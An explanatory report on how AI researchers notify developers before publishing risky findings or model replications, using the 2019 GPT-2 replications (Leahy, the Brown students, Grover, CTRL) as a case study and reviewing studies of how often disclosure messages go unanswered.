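# How AI researchers notify developers before publishing risky work, and what happens when nobody replies

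## What does it mean to notify a developer before publishing?

Notifying a developer before publishing means writing privately to the organisation that built an AI system about something potentially harmful that the researcher plans to make public. This may be a finding, such as a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. It may also be an artefact, such as a copy of a model that the developer has not released, or a dataset or training method that makes such a copy easier to build. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers have for decades warned software companies about security flaws in their products before describing them in public. AI researchers have borrowed much of the vocabulary, though some of it doesn't suit AI well.

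Much depends on who holds a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the public use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can put them online for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these arrangements into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. With a hosted model, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw a user's access. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can hardly track what they do with them, and users can more easily disable the model's content filters.

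Even when a developer withholds a model's weights, outsiders may be able to replicate the model, meaning rebuild it without the original file. According to Solaiman, this is easier with access to a technical paper on the training process, the training code, the configuration settings, and the measurements logged during training. Replicators still need data and computing power, and their copy may be worse than the original. Even so, two students replicated GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019, while its developer, OpenAI, was withholding the largest version. Replication may also be getting easier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and examined what that means for attempts to control access to them.

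### How computer security does it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone breach the security of software or a service. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the disclosure process to two questions that everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

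The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell the party that can act on a finding and publish later, on an agreed or announced date. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lays out the steps. The finder of a vulnerability reports it privately to the company that makes the product (the "vendor" in security, called the developer here). The developer verifies the report, decides how urgent it is, and prepares and tests a fix, ideally a software patch. The finder can confirm that the fix works. The finder and developer then announce the vulnerability and the fix together, and whoever runs the software installs the patch. If the finder cannot reach the developer, or the problem affects many developers, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can relay messages.

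The period between private notice and publication is the embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement, not a contract. It must end at a definite date and time and should last from a few days to a few months, and participants may not keep extending it to put off publication forever. They can leave at any time, but they should say so, and others may be slower to trust them next time. When the embargo ends, the finder may publish but does not have to. An embargo is more likely to fail the longer it lasts and the more people know the secret. These rules do not cover a developer who never answers, so finders often announce a deadline in their first message.

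A simpler policy is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, typically with working attack code and sometimes without telling the developer. People who favour it think customers should know what is wrong with the products they use so that they can take precautions, press for a repair or buy something else. Full details also let other researchers check the claim. The opposite policy is silence, which some finders choose in the hope that no attacker will find the same vulnerability, and which some developers like because it spares them bad press. Nobody can say with much confidence how well silence works because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, a vulnerability that everyone keeps secret leaves little data. A finder can also publish just enough for users to protect themselves and withhold the attack code until a fix is in place.

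### Flaw reports and release notices

All of this assumes that the developer can do something about the problem. In AI that is true of only some messages, so this report uses two terms. A flaw report tells a developer about a weakness in its system that it may be able to repair. A release notice tells a developer that someone intends to publish a model, dataset or method that the developer has withheld or considers risky. The developer cannot repair that artefact, or recall it once it is published.

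In a hypothetical case, a company runs a voice-cloning service and promises to copy a voice only with the speaker's consent. A doctoral student finds a way around the consent check. She writes to the company in March with enough detail for an engineer to repeat the result, and says she will present the work in June. Because every customer uses the company's own servers, one fix there protects them all. Waiting three months keeps her method from fraudsters while engineers make the fix. If nobody replies, the flaw remains, and she cannot tell whether anyone is working on it. In June she will either reveal the method to people who would abuse it or leave customers unaware of a danger that somebody else may already have found.

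In an invented example of a release notice, another company has described a more convincing voice model in a paper but withheld the weights for fear of fraud. Two engineers rebuild the model at home and write to the company in March to say that they will put their weights online in June. The company has nothing to patch, but it can share the results of its own misuse tests, try to talk the engineers out of the release, or use the time to finish a tool that detects cloned speech. Others outside the company, such as banks that identify customers by voice, have the most to do. They need to hear about the release and may need much longer than three months to prepare. If the company doesn't reply, the engineers decide using only what they know, and the release goes ahead by default. A reply in July, even with an apology and a good argument, would come too late because strangers would already have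 the weights.

Silence therefore has different consequences in the two cases. If nobody answers a flaw report, the student can still try a coordinator or publish only part of what she knows, and a late reply can still lead to a repair. A release notice could only have changed the decision or prepared people for it, and if nobody answers, it does neither. Argument does sometimes change the decision. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, mentions Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had announced that he would publish a replication and changed his mind after talking to researchers.

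Developers give themselves time in a similar way through staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, with time to study each. OpenAI released GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (roughly, its weights) in February 2019, a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, came nine months after the first. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the intervals were for studying risks and benefits and letting researchers and the public adjust. The plan depends on nobody else publishing the large version first, whether by replicating it or leaking it. Solaiman notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it through hosted access only.

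OpenAI called its GPT-2 plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think borrowing the phrase is misleading. A software patch often takes only weeks, fully closes the hole and spreads over the internet, but many misuses of AI exploit people's habits instead of code. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no update can switch off. I find this a convincing explanation of why release notices are the harder kind.

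 That difficulty is why the length of an embargo matters less for a release notice than whether anyone can use the time.

### How AI flaws differ from software vulnerabilities

Flaw reports are closer to the security model, but they do not match it either. AI researchers now use "flaw" broadly to mean any behaviour or weakness of an AI system that could cause harm, whether or not it is a security bug, though exact definitions vary. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, count any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, which works only if the developer has written down what the model is for. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, count anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

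The first difficulty is proving that a model has a flaw worth reporting. Models are probabilistic, so the same question can get a harmless answer forty-nine times and a dangerous one the fiftieth. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of misses may require only new training data. A repeatable method of getting past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Developers cannot accept some other kinds of output even once. Most cases fall between these extremes, and people can reasonably disagree about them. A finder may send in damning examples that reflect only how she picked them, or a developer may reject a sound report by saying that the system is performing within normal limits, based on figures that no outsider can check.

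Hosted models make checking even harder, because users often cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders cannot reproduce a problem after it has been fixed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the location and how the user accessed the model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

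Repair is also less predictable, and may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or narrowing what it is supposed to do. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, once they learn of it. The difficulty can depend on the flaw. A developer can add a filter around a hosted model without changing its weights, whereas a bias learned in training may be spread throughout the weights.

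The finder also has to work out whom to tell. One flaw may affect many models, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to write to each developer separately. Products built on a shared model add to the list of recipients, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products and services. Sometimes there is no obvious recipient. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard training procedure. Nobody had a list of the companies that had deployed such classifiers, and the procedure's inventors had not deployed any themselves.

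Finally, no developer can centrally patch weights that people have downloaded. A cloud provider can often fix a fault quickly for most of its customers, while fixes to installed software take longer because people have to apply the update. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but the old file still works. Other people may also have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further for their own purposes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that programmes for receiving reports now have to account for these uncontrolled versions. A flaw report about such a model is partly like a release notice, because the developer can correct the next version and warn people about the last one.

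### The case for notice, and the case against

The main argument for giving notice is that announcing a problem before anyone has a remedy can favour attackers until one arrives, and a private warning shortens or removes that interval. How much this helps depends on the defence. A short embargo helps a great deal if engineers can fix the problem in a week, but a month's delay does little if the defence requires millions of people to stop trusting voices on the telephone.

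Notice also gives the developer a chance to catch the finder's mistakes. The finder may have tested an old version or mistaken a random failure for a pattern. Replicators can misjudge how good their copy is, or not know about misuse the developer has already studied. Both kinds of notice have this benefit, even when there is no patch. But someone has to read the messages, and that costs money. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI that sorting and managing reports could take significant resources.

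But delay also leaves users exposed to a danger they have not heard of, and it protects nobody if attackers already have the knowledge. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that publication delays for software vulnerabilities are often only about a month, while OpenAI had held GPT-2 back for several months. He and his co-author also wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do what they had done. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that malicious groups differ in ability, and that publication most helps those that could use a model but could not have made it. Released weights especially help people who cannot afford the training. This argument seems right for an expensive model but weaker for one that students can rebuild.

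The other objection is that a developer who sees critical research in advance may try to influence it. The developer can dispute the findings in private, ask for softer wording, or keep requesting another month. Some bug bounties, programmes that pay for valid reports, have confidentiality terms under which a researcher who publishes early loses the reward or, in some cases, a promise of protection from legal action. Release notices raise a wider concern. Solaiman counts the concentration of power in a few rich companies among the main reasons for giving outsiders access to models, and a custom of asking those companies before releasing a rival copy would strengthen them further.

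Much of this objection applies to asking permission rather than giving notice. A researcher can name a publication date and invite corrections without letting the developer decide whether to publish. Even so, an embargo is not always worth offering. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives worse financial advice to one ethnic group. There is hardly any attacker to hide this from, and the people affected could protect themselves as soon as they knew. The developer should still get a chance to point out errors, but that may take days, while retraining the model could take months.

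## What happened when outsiders replicated GPT-2?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions of the model. Several groups rebuilt the full model, or something close to it, before OpenAI released its own that November. The groups differed a good deal in whether they told OpenAI and in what they said.

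The fullest account is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. He puts the computing cost of a replication at $25,000 to $50,000, too much for most amateurs but affordable for a university group or a student with a generous sponsor. The training text came from public web pages, so data was less of an obstacle. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

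In early March, a few weeks before the replications, OpenAI's staff and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner for researchers and managers to talk about publishing risky work. The guests could not agree on whether a company should check its papers for malicious uses before publishing them, and they did not settle how one group should tell another about a planned release.

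### The companies that waited

Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, trained its own GPT-2 model soon after the February announcement. In May it wrote on its blog that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, had a similar model by August but published only a 345-million-parameter version, about the size of the GPT-2 then available. It said people were exaggerating the danger of machine-written fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter.

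NVIDIA, which makes the chips used to train models, built an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August and published the code without the weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had described in June. Neither company needed a private conversation to do this, because OpenAI had announced what it was withholding and anyone could match it. Withholding suited companies that had a reputation to protect. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane could not interview the people behind several of the quieter decisions, so some of what he reports about companies' motives comes from OpenAI staff, who had reason to think that their example had worked.

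Withholding the weights also only partly restricted access to models like GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who later published a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could train such a model using NVIDIA's code.

### Grover, a model for writing fake news

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was less deferential. In late May, after about two months' work, it published Grover, a set of GPT-2-like models trained to write false news stories, along with detectors for such stories. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

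Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that researchers at the University of Washington had applied to OpenAI for access to GPT-2 to study machine-written disinformation. OpenAI offered a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any control over how words were selected. The researchers wanted that control because OpenAI's simple selection method makes the output unusually easy to detect. They concluded that they could not do their research on those terms, so they built their own model.

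The team at first withheld its largest text generator because Zellers had heard that publishing it might "rub people the wrong way", but it published the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors. Other researchers could email Zellers to request the largest generator. Zellers searched for their names on Google before sending it, and said that writing from a university address might help. This was much faster than OpenAI's process of negotiating contracts, though an impostor could easily have passed the check. In September, after other large models had become public, the team released the largest generator to everyone.

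Accounts differ somewhat on how much OpenAI knew. Solaiman and colleagues praise the caution of Grover's researchers and write that the team discussed its findings with people at OpenAI. Shevlane writes that the team did not communicate with OpenAI before the first release. Both can be true if the discussions came afterwards. Shevlane presumably means communication about the release, because the university had already been in touch about access. OpenAI knew that these researchers wanted to study GPT-2, but it doesn't seem to have known that they were about to publish the means of training a similar model.

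### Connor Leahy's announcement

Connor Leahy, the Munich student who changed his mind about publishing, had no employer to restrain him. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's warnings made the project more attractive to him because it was "much cooler to do something scary". He spent about 200 hours on it during his university vacation, using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google.

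Leahy (2019) announced the result on 6 June in a blog post, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He said he would release the full-size model on 1 July, asked readers to try to change his mind, and told them how to reach him. He emailed OpenAI at the same time. By the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, and two of the GPT-2 paper's authors, who by Leahy's account were Alec Radford, the first author, and Jeff Wu.

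Clark gave Leahy more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including the Russian disinformation campaign on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found Clark understanding and no longer thought of OpenAI as a behemoth. After the call, he took the risks more seriously but still intended to release the model.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make very powerful AI safe. Shlegeris told him that this model would probably do little harm, but that releasing it might set a bad custom. He argued that somebody would one day build a dangerous system, and by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when a colleague had safety concerns, without mocking the colleague for it. Leahy admired MIRI's work and agreed at once. He did not want to become famous for breaking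 the custom before it had formed. On 13 June, a week after announcing his plan to release the model, he wrote that he would keep it to himself.

The model Leahy had decided to withhold was weaker than he had thought. In his *Addendum* (2019), published the same day, he admitted that he had announced it in a rush after getting "cold feet". He had let training text leak into the test text, used measures he didn't fully understand, and taken his published samples from a half-trained version. With OpenAI's help, he measured the copy properly. The scores below show how badly each model predicts words in three standard collections of text, so lower is better.

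| Test text | GPT-2, full size | Leahy's copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy now thought his model was less dangerous at generating text than the smallest version of GPT-2, which had been public since February. He believed he knew what had gone wrong and could easily fix it. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and his main mistake was training on too little text. Even the weak copy might have saved somebody part of the cost of training a better one, which was one reason Leahy gave for withholding it.

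The case is good evidence that contact can correct a replicator's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can stop a dangerous release. OpenAI could run tests on the original that Leahy could not, and within a week he went from announcing a full-strength GPT-2 to admitting that he didn't have one. But his two posts of 13 June announced the poor results together with his decision not to release the model, and a disappointing model is easier to give up than a good one. He said that the model's power didn't affect his main argument, which may be true, but he never had a strong model to test that with.

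He also did not come to oppose open models in general. He went on to found EleutherAI, which began as a hobby project during the pandemic. In an interview in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he discusses why EleutherAI makes its models public.

### Should he have written privately first?

Leahy notified OpenAI and the public at the same time, and people on an online forum argued about whether that was right. One commenter thought the cooperative approach was to email OpenAI privately instead of issuing "a public ultimatum". The commenter would have waited two or three days for a reply, then warned OpenAI that he would go public if he heard nothing in another two or three days.

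A defender of Leahy replied that the private conversation had not changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris, who did change it, confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public post. The post also let anyone with a good argument come forward, including people neither Leahy nor OpenAI would have thought to ask. Someone else added that a custom of giving notice spreads faster if people can see others following it.

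The critic answered that nobody could have predicted Shlegeris's part, and that Leahy could always have published his reasoning later if the private talks failed. This seems right. Writing to OpenAI a week earlier would have had almost no downside for Leahy, and he would still have had time for the public argument before 1 July. He might also have learned that his copy was weak before publicly calling it strong. The defender came close to agreeing, and suggested a private email with a promise to publish the reasoning a week later.

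But the public notice led to the argument that persuaded Leahy, and he would have missed it under a rule that release notices go only to the developer. The developer has a stake in the decision, and an outsider who suspects it of greed, as Leahy did, has some reason to discount what it tells him. Shlegeris had no model to protect and readily conceded that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Leahy also already respected Shlegeris's institute, so the same argument might have failed with another student.

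Publicity caused problems that people on the forum said little about. Leahy's post reached far beyond the people who could assess the risk, drawing responses from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and even a Spanish website about pregnancy. It also embarrassed the Google team that sponsored him. When Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two students at Brown, asked the same team for computing power, its staff were happy to help but, according to Gokaslan, wanted them to release the model quietly so that the press would not write about Google giving out "lots of dangerous compute". The attention Leahy attracted had made Google warier of public announcements, though it was not telling the students to hide their work from OpenAI.

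### The students at Brown

Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access from OpenAI. They also wanted an open version that researchers could compare later models against. On 22 August they published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that anyone could download, the first with roughly the strength of the full GPT-2. According to Shevlane, it generally scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than the second largest.

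Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling carried out the replication. They argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that their work showed it wasn't. They considered releasing their model a reasonable first step against future abuse, because many others could do the same replication and large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

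The students estimated that training the model cost about $50,000. The whole project used ten times as much of Google's computing because they trained ten versions, though the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody patient could have done it for under $10,000. The cost of training a model of that class has since fallen to around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

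The students saved themselves much of the work by adapting Grover's published code to train a model like GPT-2, keeping most of the settings. The Grover team had withheld its most capable generator out of partial respect for OpenAI's plan, but the code it did release helped defeat that plan three months later.

The students who replicated GPT-2 wrote to its developers and heard nothing. Their post says that they made "multiple attempts" to contact the GPT-2 paper's authors to clarify details of the model and how OpenAI had evaluated it, and that these attempts failed. Shevlane similarly describes emails asking some of the authors for technical advice on building the model. He adds that the students did not speak to OpenAI's policy team about their plans to release it.

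On this evidence, what went unanswered was a request for help with a replication, not a release notice. An author who read the emails might have guessed that someone was rebuilding GPT-2, but would have had to ask whether they meant to publish it. A question about evaluation settings is also easy to leave for later, whatever else the author is doing. (How often researchers' messages go unanswered in general is the subject of the next section.)

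In June OpenAI had answered Leahy by the next day, and the paper's first author had joined the call, so the company was willing to talk to a student with a copy of its model. But Leahy had written about a planned release and given a date, while thousands of words on the same subject were spreading online, whereas the Brown students sent technical questions to technical people. It would be a mistake to conclude from the students' case that OpenAI ignored warnings, or from Leahy's that a polite private email would have got the same attention.

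AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, files the replication under "model theft". The label fits badly because the students took nothing from OpenAI's computers and worked from what the company and others had published. The entry's main lesson is sounder, namely that a bad actor with the skill and computing power could have done the same before anyone was ready.

### Salesforce and the end of the embargo

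In September a team at Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could choose the style of its text, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to malicious people, but CTRL was easier to steer than the model OpenAI was withholding.

Shevlane found that the researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team beforehand but did discuss the release with staff at the Partnership on AI. They also published an ethical case for the release, arguing that other scientists needed the model to check the results and develop defences, and that voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to govern misuse. They asked users not to promote violence or hatred, in a statement they admitted had no legal force.

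Consulting a third party was a sensible way for Salesforce to get an outside opinion, and OpenAI was also working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms. But a third party can advise on a release without the developer getting any time to respond. OpenAI had no more chance to make its case to Salesforce than to the students, even though Salesforce was a large company whose staff could easily have found someone at OpenAI to call.

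On 5 November OpenAI published the full GPT-2. It said that although others had released larger models since August, it had kept to its original plan to give the community a complete example of staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

The table sets out who told whom. "Contact" here means contact before the group's first release or, for Leahy, before he decided against one.

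| Group | Whom it contacted | Channel | Reply | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May | No known private contact with OpenAI about release | Public blog post | None known | A chatbot demonstration, but no large model |
| Grover team, late May | OpenAI, about access to GPT-2 and not about Grover's release | Application for access | Offer of restricted access | Training code, detectors and smaller generators; the largest generator followed in September |
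| Connor Leahy, June | OpenAI and the public | Email and blog post | Call by the next day | His code, but not the full-size model |
| AI21, August | No known private contact with OpenAI about release | Public blog post | None known | A 345-million-parameter version |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, 22 August | Some of the GPT-2 paper's authors, with technical questions | Email | None | A 1.5-billion-parameter copy and its training data |
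| Salesforce, September | Partnership on AI | Discussion with staff | Discussion of the release | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could download something like the full GPT-2, and several groups held back that might not have otherwise.

### What OpenAI learned about reaching other groups

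In a post on 20 August, six months after the first announcement, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them. It too had found coordination "difficult, but possible". It noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, though the Brown students released one two days later.

According to a footnote in the same post, it is difficult for two organisations to discuss an unreleased model because they have to talk candidly about systems they regard as trade secrets. OpenAI had a policy team and plenty of contacts, but, much like a student looking for a contact address, it often did not know whom to approach inside another organisation or what procedure the two sides should follow.

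OpenAI was more pessimistic by November, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts" because researchers usually keep results private until the paper comes out. This can be consistent with the earlier figure, since a group may mention that it has a model without saying when it will publish, and OpenAI could only count the groups it knew about. Before February, it had not known whether other laboratories were close to building something similar.

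Solaiman and colleagues recommend that AI organisations build communication channels with one another and experiment with how they use them. They accept that organisations can have legitimate reasons to keep unpublished research private, including confidentiality agreements. But whether it is worth withholding a model depends on what others plan to publish, and a developer that cannot find out has to guess. The recommendation is sensible, but it does not say who should answer messages, how quickly, or what a sender should put in them. Because it is about links between organisations, it also offers little to a student who belongs to none of them.

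OpenAI gave four research organisations it had chosen access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Its template contract required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. There was no comparable notification procedure for outsiders without a contract, who were far more likely to publish a full copy of the model.

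Solaiman and colleagues also write that if OpenAI found people misusing its models, it would have to alert those at risk and agree on a response. How to notify the people at risk remained an open question.

Some concerns could reach authors through informal contacts. Cameron was in touch with similar teams at other companies, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and large companies review their researchers' papers before publication. Universities have far less power to stop a paper. According to Shevlane, Google was also well placed to learn of the projects early. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce had all trained their models on Google's cloud computers, the students for free, and the Google team that supported them could have known about their work long before OpenAI did. That team had little reason to discourage them because, as Gokaslan explained, models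 like GPT-2 were good advertising for Google's chips.

### Would a reply have changed the Brown release?

If one of the paper's authors had replied to the students in August but only answered their question, he would have helped them evaluate their model properly and perhaps improve it. That would have been good science, but it would have done little for OpenAI's plan. To affect the release, he would have had to ask what they planned to do with the model, or pass their message to Clark's team, which could then have argued for delay.

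The argument would have been hard to win by that stage. OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August, as the students mention in their post. Their release added the step from that model to the full one, which was small by OpenAI's measure. When OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, the 774-million model scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91. The students did not have these figures in August, but OpenAI later cited the narrow gap as a reason it was more inclined to release the full model.

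They also disagreed with the strategy, and a private briefing on misuse had not persuaded Leahy. Shlegeris's argument about custom might have been more persuasive, since it did not require them to think GPT-2 was dangerous. But their copy worked, unlike Leahy's, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted the argument.

On the other hand, OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter version two days earlier meant that the replicators had less to lose by waiting. OpenAI had just said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million version gave it reason to stop. In a reply, OpenAI could have offered the replicators the full model for research in the meantime, under the same contract as its partners, and asked them to hold their own model until OpenAI's came out. This would have let them study GPT-2, but it would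 not have let them give other researchers an open version, as they wanted, or prove their point about how easy replication was.

If the students had waited, they would have delayed a malicious user by a few weeks at most. OpenAI published the full model 75 days after the students did, and Salesforce released CTRL in September without consulting OpenAI. The delay might have been useful if someone had been using it to finish a defence, but OpenAI had found little evidence of planned misuse in its monitoring.

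A better offer from OpenAI in the spring might have made more difference. Its offer to the University of Washington was too restrictive for the research the applicants had in mind, so they built Grover, and the Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 from Grover's code. If OpenAI had given the Washington group fuller access in April, the Brown students might have lacked their easiest starting point. They might have found another, since NVIDIA published its own training code in August, so fuller access might not have prevented the copy. Still, both groups had wanted to study GPT-2 before they thought of replacing it, and at that stage OpenAI could offer them access to the model as well as arguments.

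A delay would not have covered everything the students released, either. To train their model, they had collected a large body of text from web pages linked on Reddit, imitating OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and they made that text public too. Gokaslan told Brown's news service that the dataset had become a de facto industry standard because OpenAI never released its own (*AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, Brown University, 2023). It was still in wide use four years later, although the students' weights had lost their importance once OpenAI published the original model in November.

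## How often do messages from outside researchers go unanswered, and why?

The Brown students wrote to the GPT-2 authors and heard nothing, which was not unusual. The following month, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reported that machine-learning authors had answered Raff's questions about half the time. Reply rates in other counts range from a few per cent to a little over half, depending on who is writing to whom and about what.

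### Authors of machine-learning papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to rebuild the algorithms in 255 papers from their descriptions, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, and he reproduced 162. He emailed the authors about 50 papers, often because the description skipped a step or omitted a setting.

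He had excluded papers by friends, colleagues and advisers, so he was mostly writing to strangers. He counted a reply from any author as an answer, and counted a paper as unanswered only after writing to all its authors. By this generous definition, he got answers about 26 papers, or 52%. The chance that a particular person replies is probably lower. If a paper has three authors who decide independently, and each has a 22% chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply is about 52%.

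Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied to him, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies don't explain the whole gap. Raff suggests that hearing from an author may have motivated him to keep trying. Authors who know that their method works may also be more willing to discuss it. And he seems to have asked about the harder papers, since he reproduced 68% of those he didn't ask about and only 46% of those he did.

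These figures create a dilemma for researchers who withhold a model. Answering technical questions is normally good scientific manners, but the answers can also decide whether a replication works. Researchers who worry about misuse therefore have some reason not to reply, although the Brown students managed their replication without help.

### AI companies

AI companies did no better in two more recent counts. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) describes the capabilities and safety features of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries on their own products. By publication, 23% had responded, and the AI Agent Index website lists only four substantive responses out of a possible 30. I would have expected more, since the companies obviously stood to benefit from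 an accurate description and were not being asked for secrets. Perhaps some did not want to put anything about safety in writing.

The other count, by the cloud security company Wiz, covers more urgent warnings. Wiz searched public code for passwords and access keys belonging to companies on the AI 50, Forbes magazine's list of leading AI companies. It found leaks at 65% of those with any presence on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, almost half of the warnings it then sent either failed to reach the company or got no response. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. SecurityWeek reported that some of the leaked keys could have exposed private models and training data, and that Wiz praised ElevenLabs and LangChain for responding quickly.

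Of these measurements, this one comes closest to showing how companies respond to AI flaw reports, but it probably overstates how often they would reply. A leaked key is easy to verify and quick to replace, and Wiz is a well-known security firm. A student reporting a complicated finding about a model's behaviour would be less well known and would need more of the reader's time. On the other hand, the list includes young companies with few staff, and a large laboratory may respond more often.

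### Notices sent to thousands of websites

Security researchers have studied unanswered messages on a much larger scale by writing to people who run faulty websites and networks. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of parties of problems in their networks and varied the messages to see what worked. More detailed messages led to more repairs, but a second round of messages to network operators did not.

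In the same year, for *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues divided more than 44,000 vulnerable websites roughly at random into five equal groups. They wrote to the first group at standard addresses such as security@ and webmaster@, and to the second through the contact in the domain's registration record. For two more groups, they asked either the company hosting the site or a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency team, to pass the message on. They did not notify the last group, to see how many sites got repaired anyway.

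Out of 35,832 reports, only 2,064 (5.8%) demonstrably arrived. The researchers judged this from replies and from visits to an online report, so an owner who read the email and deleted it would not count. About 40% of the owners who read the report fixed the problem. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still open to attack. (The researchers later corrected some of their fix rates for the different channels in an *Errata Slip*, so anyone comparing channels should not use the original figures.)

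Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried to find out where the messages were getting lost. Over six weeks in early 2017, they wrote to the operators of about 20,000 websites and, for comparison, did not contact about 4,000 others. Some sites were accidentally publishing their own source code, and others were running an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites. One batch of emails contained an image that loaded from the researchers' server, which showed when somebody had opened the message. The table shows what happened to that batch.

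| Stage | Sites exposing source code | Sites with outdated WordPress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers sent emails | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened at least one email | 490 | 642 |
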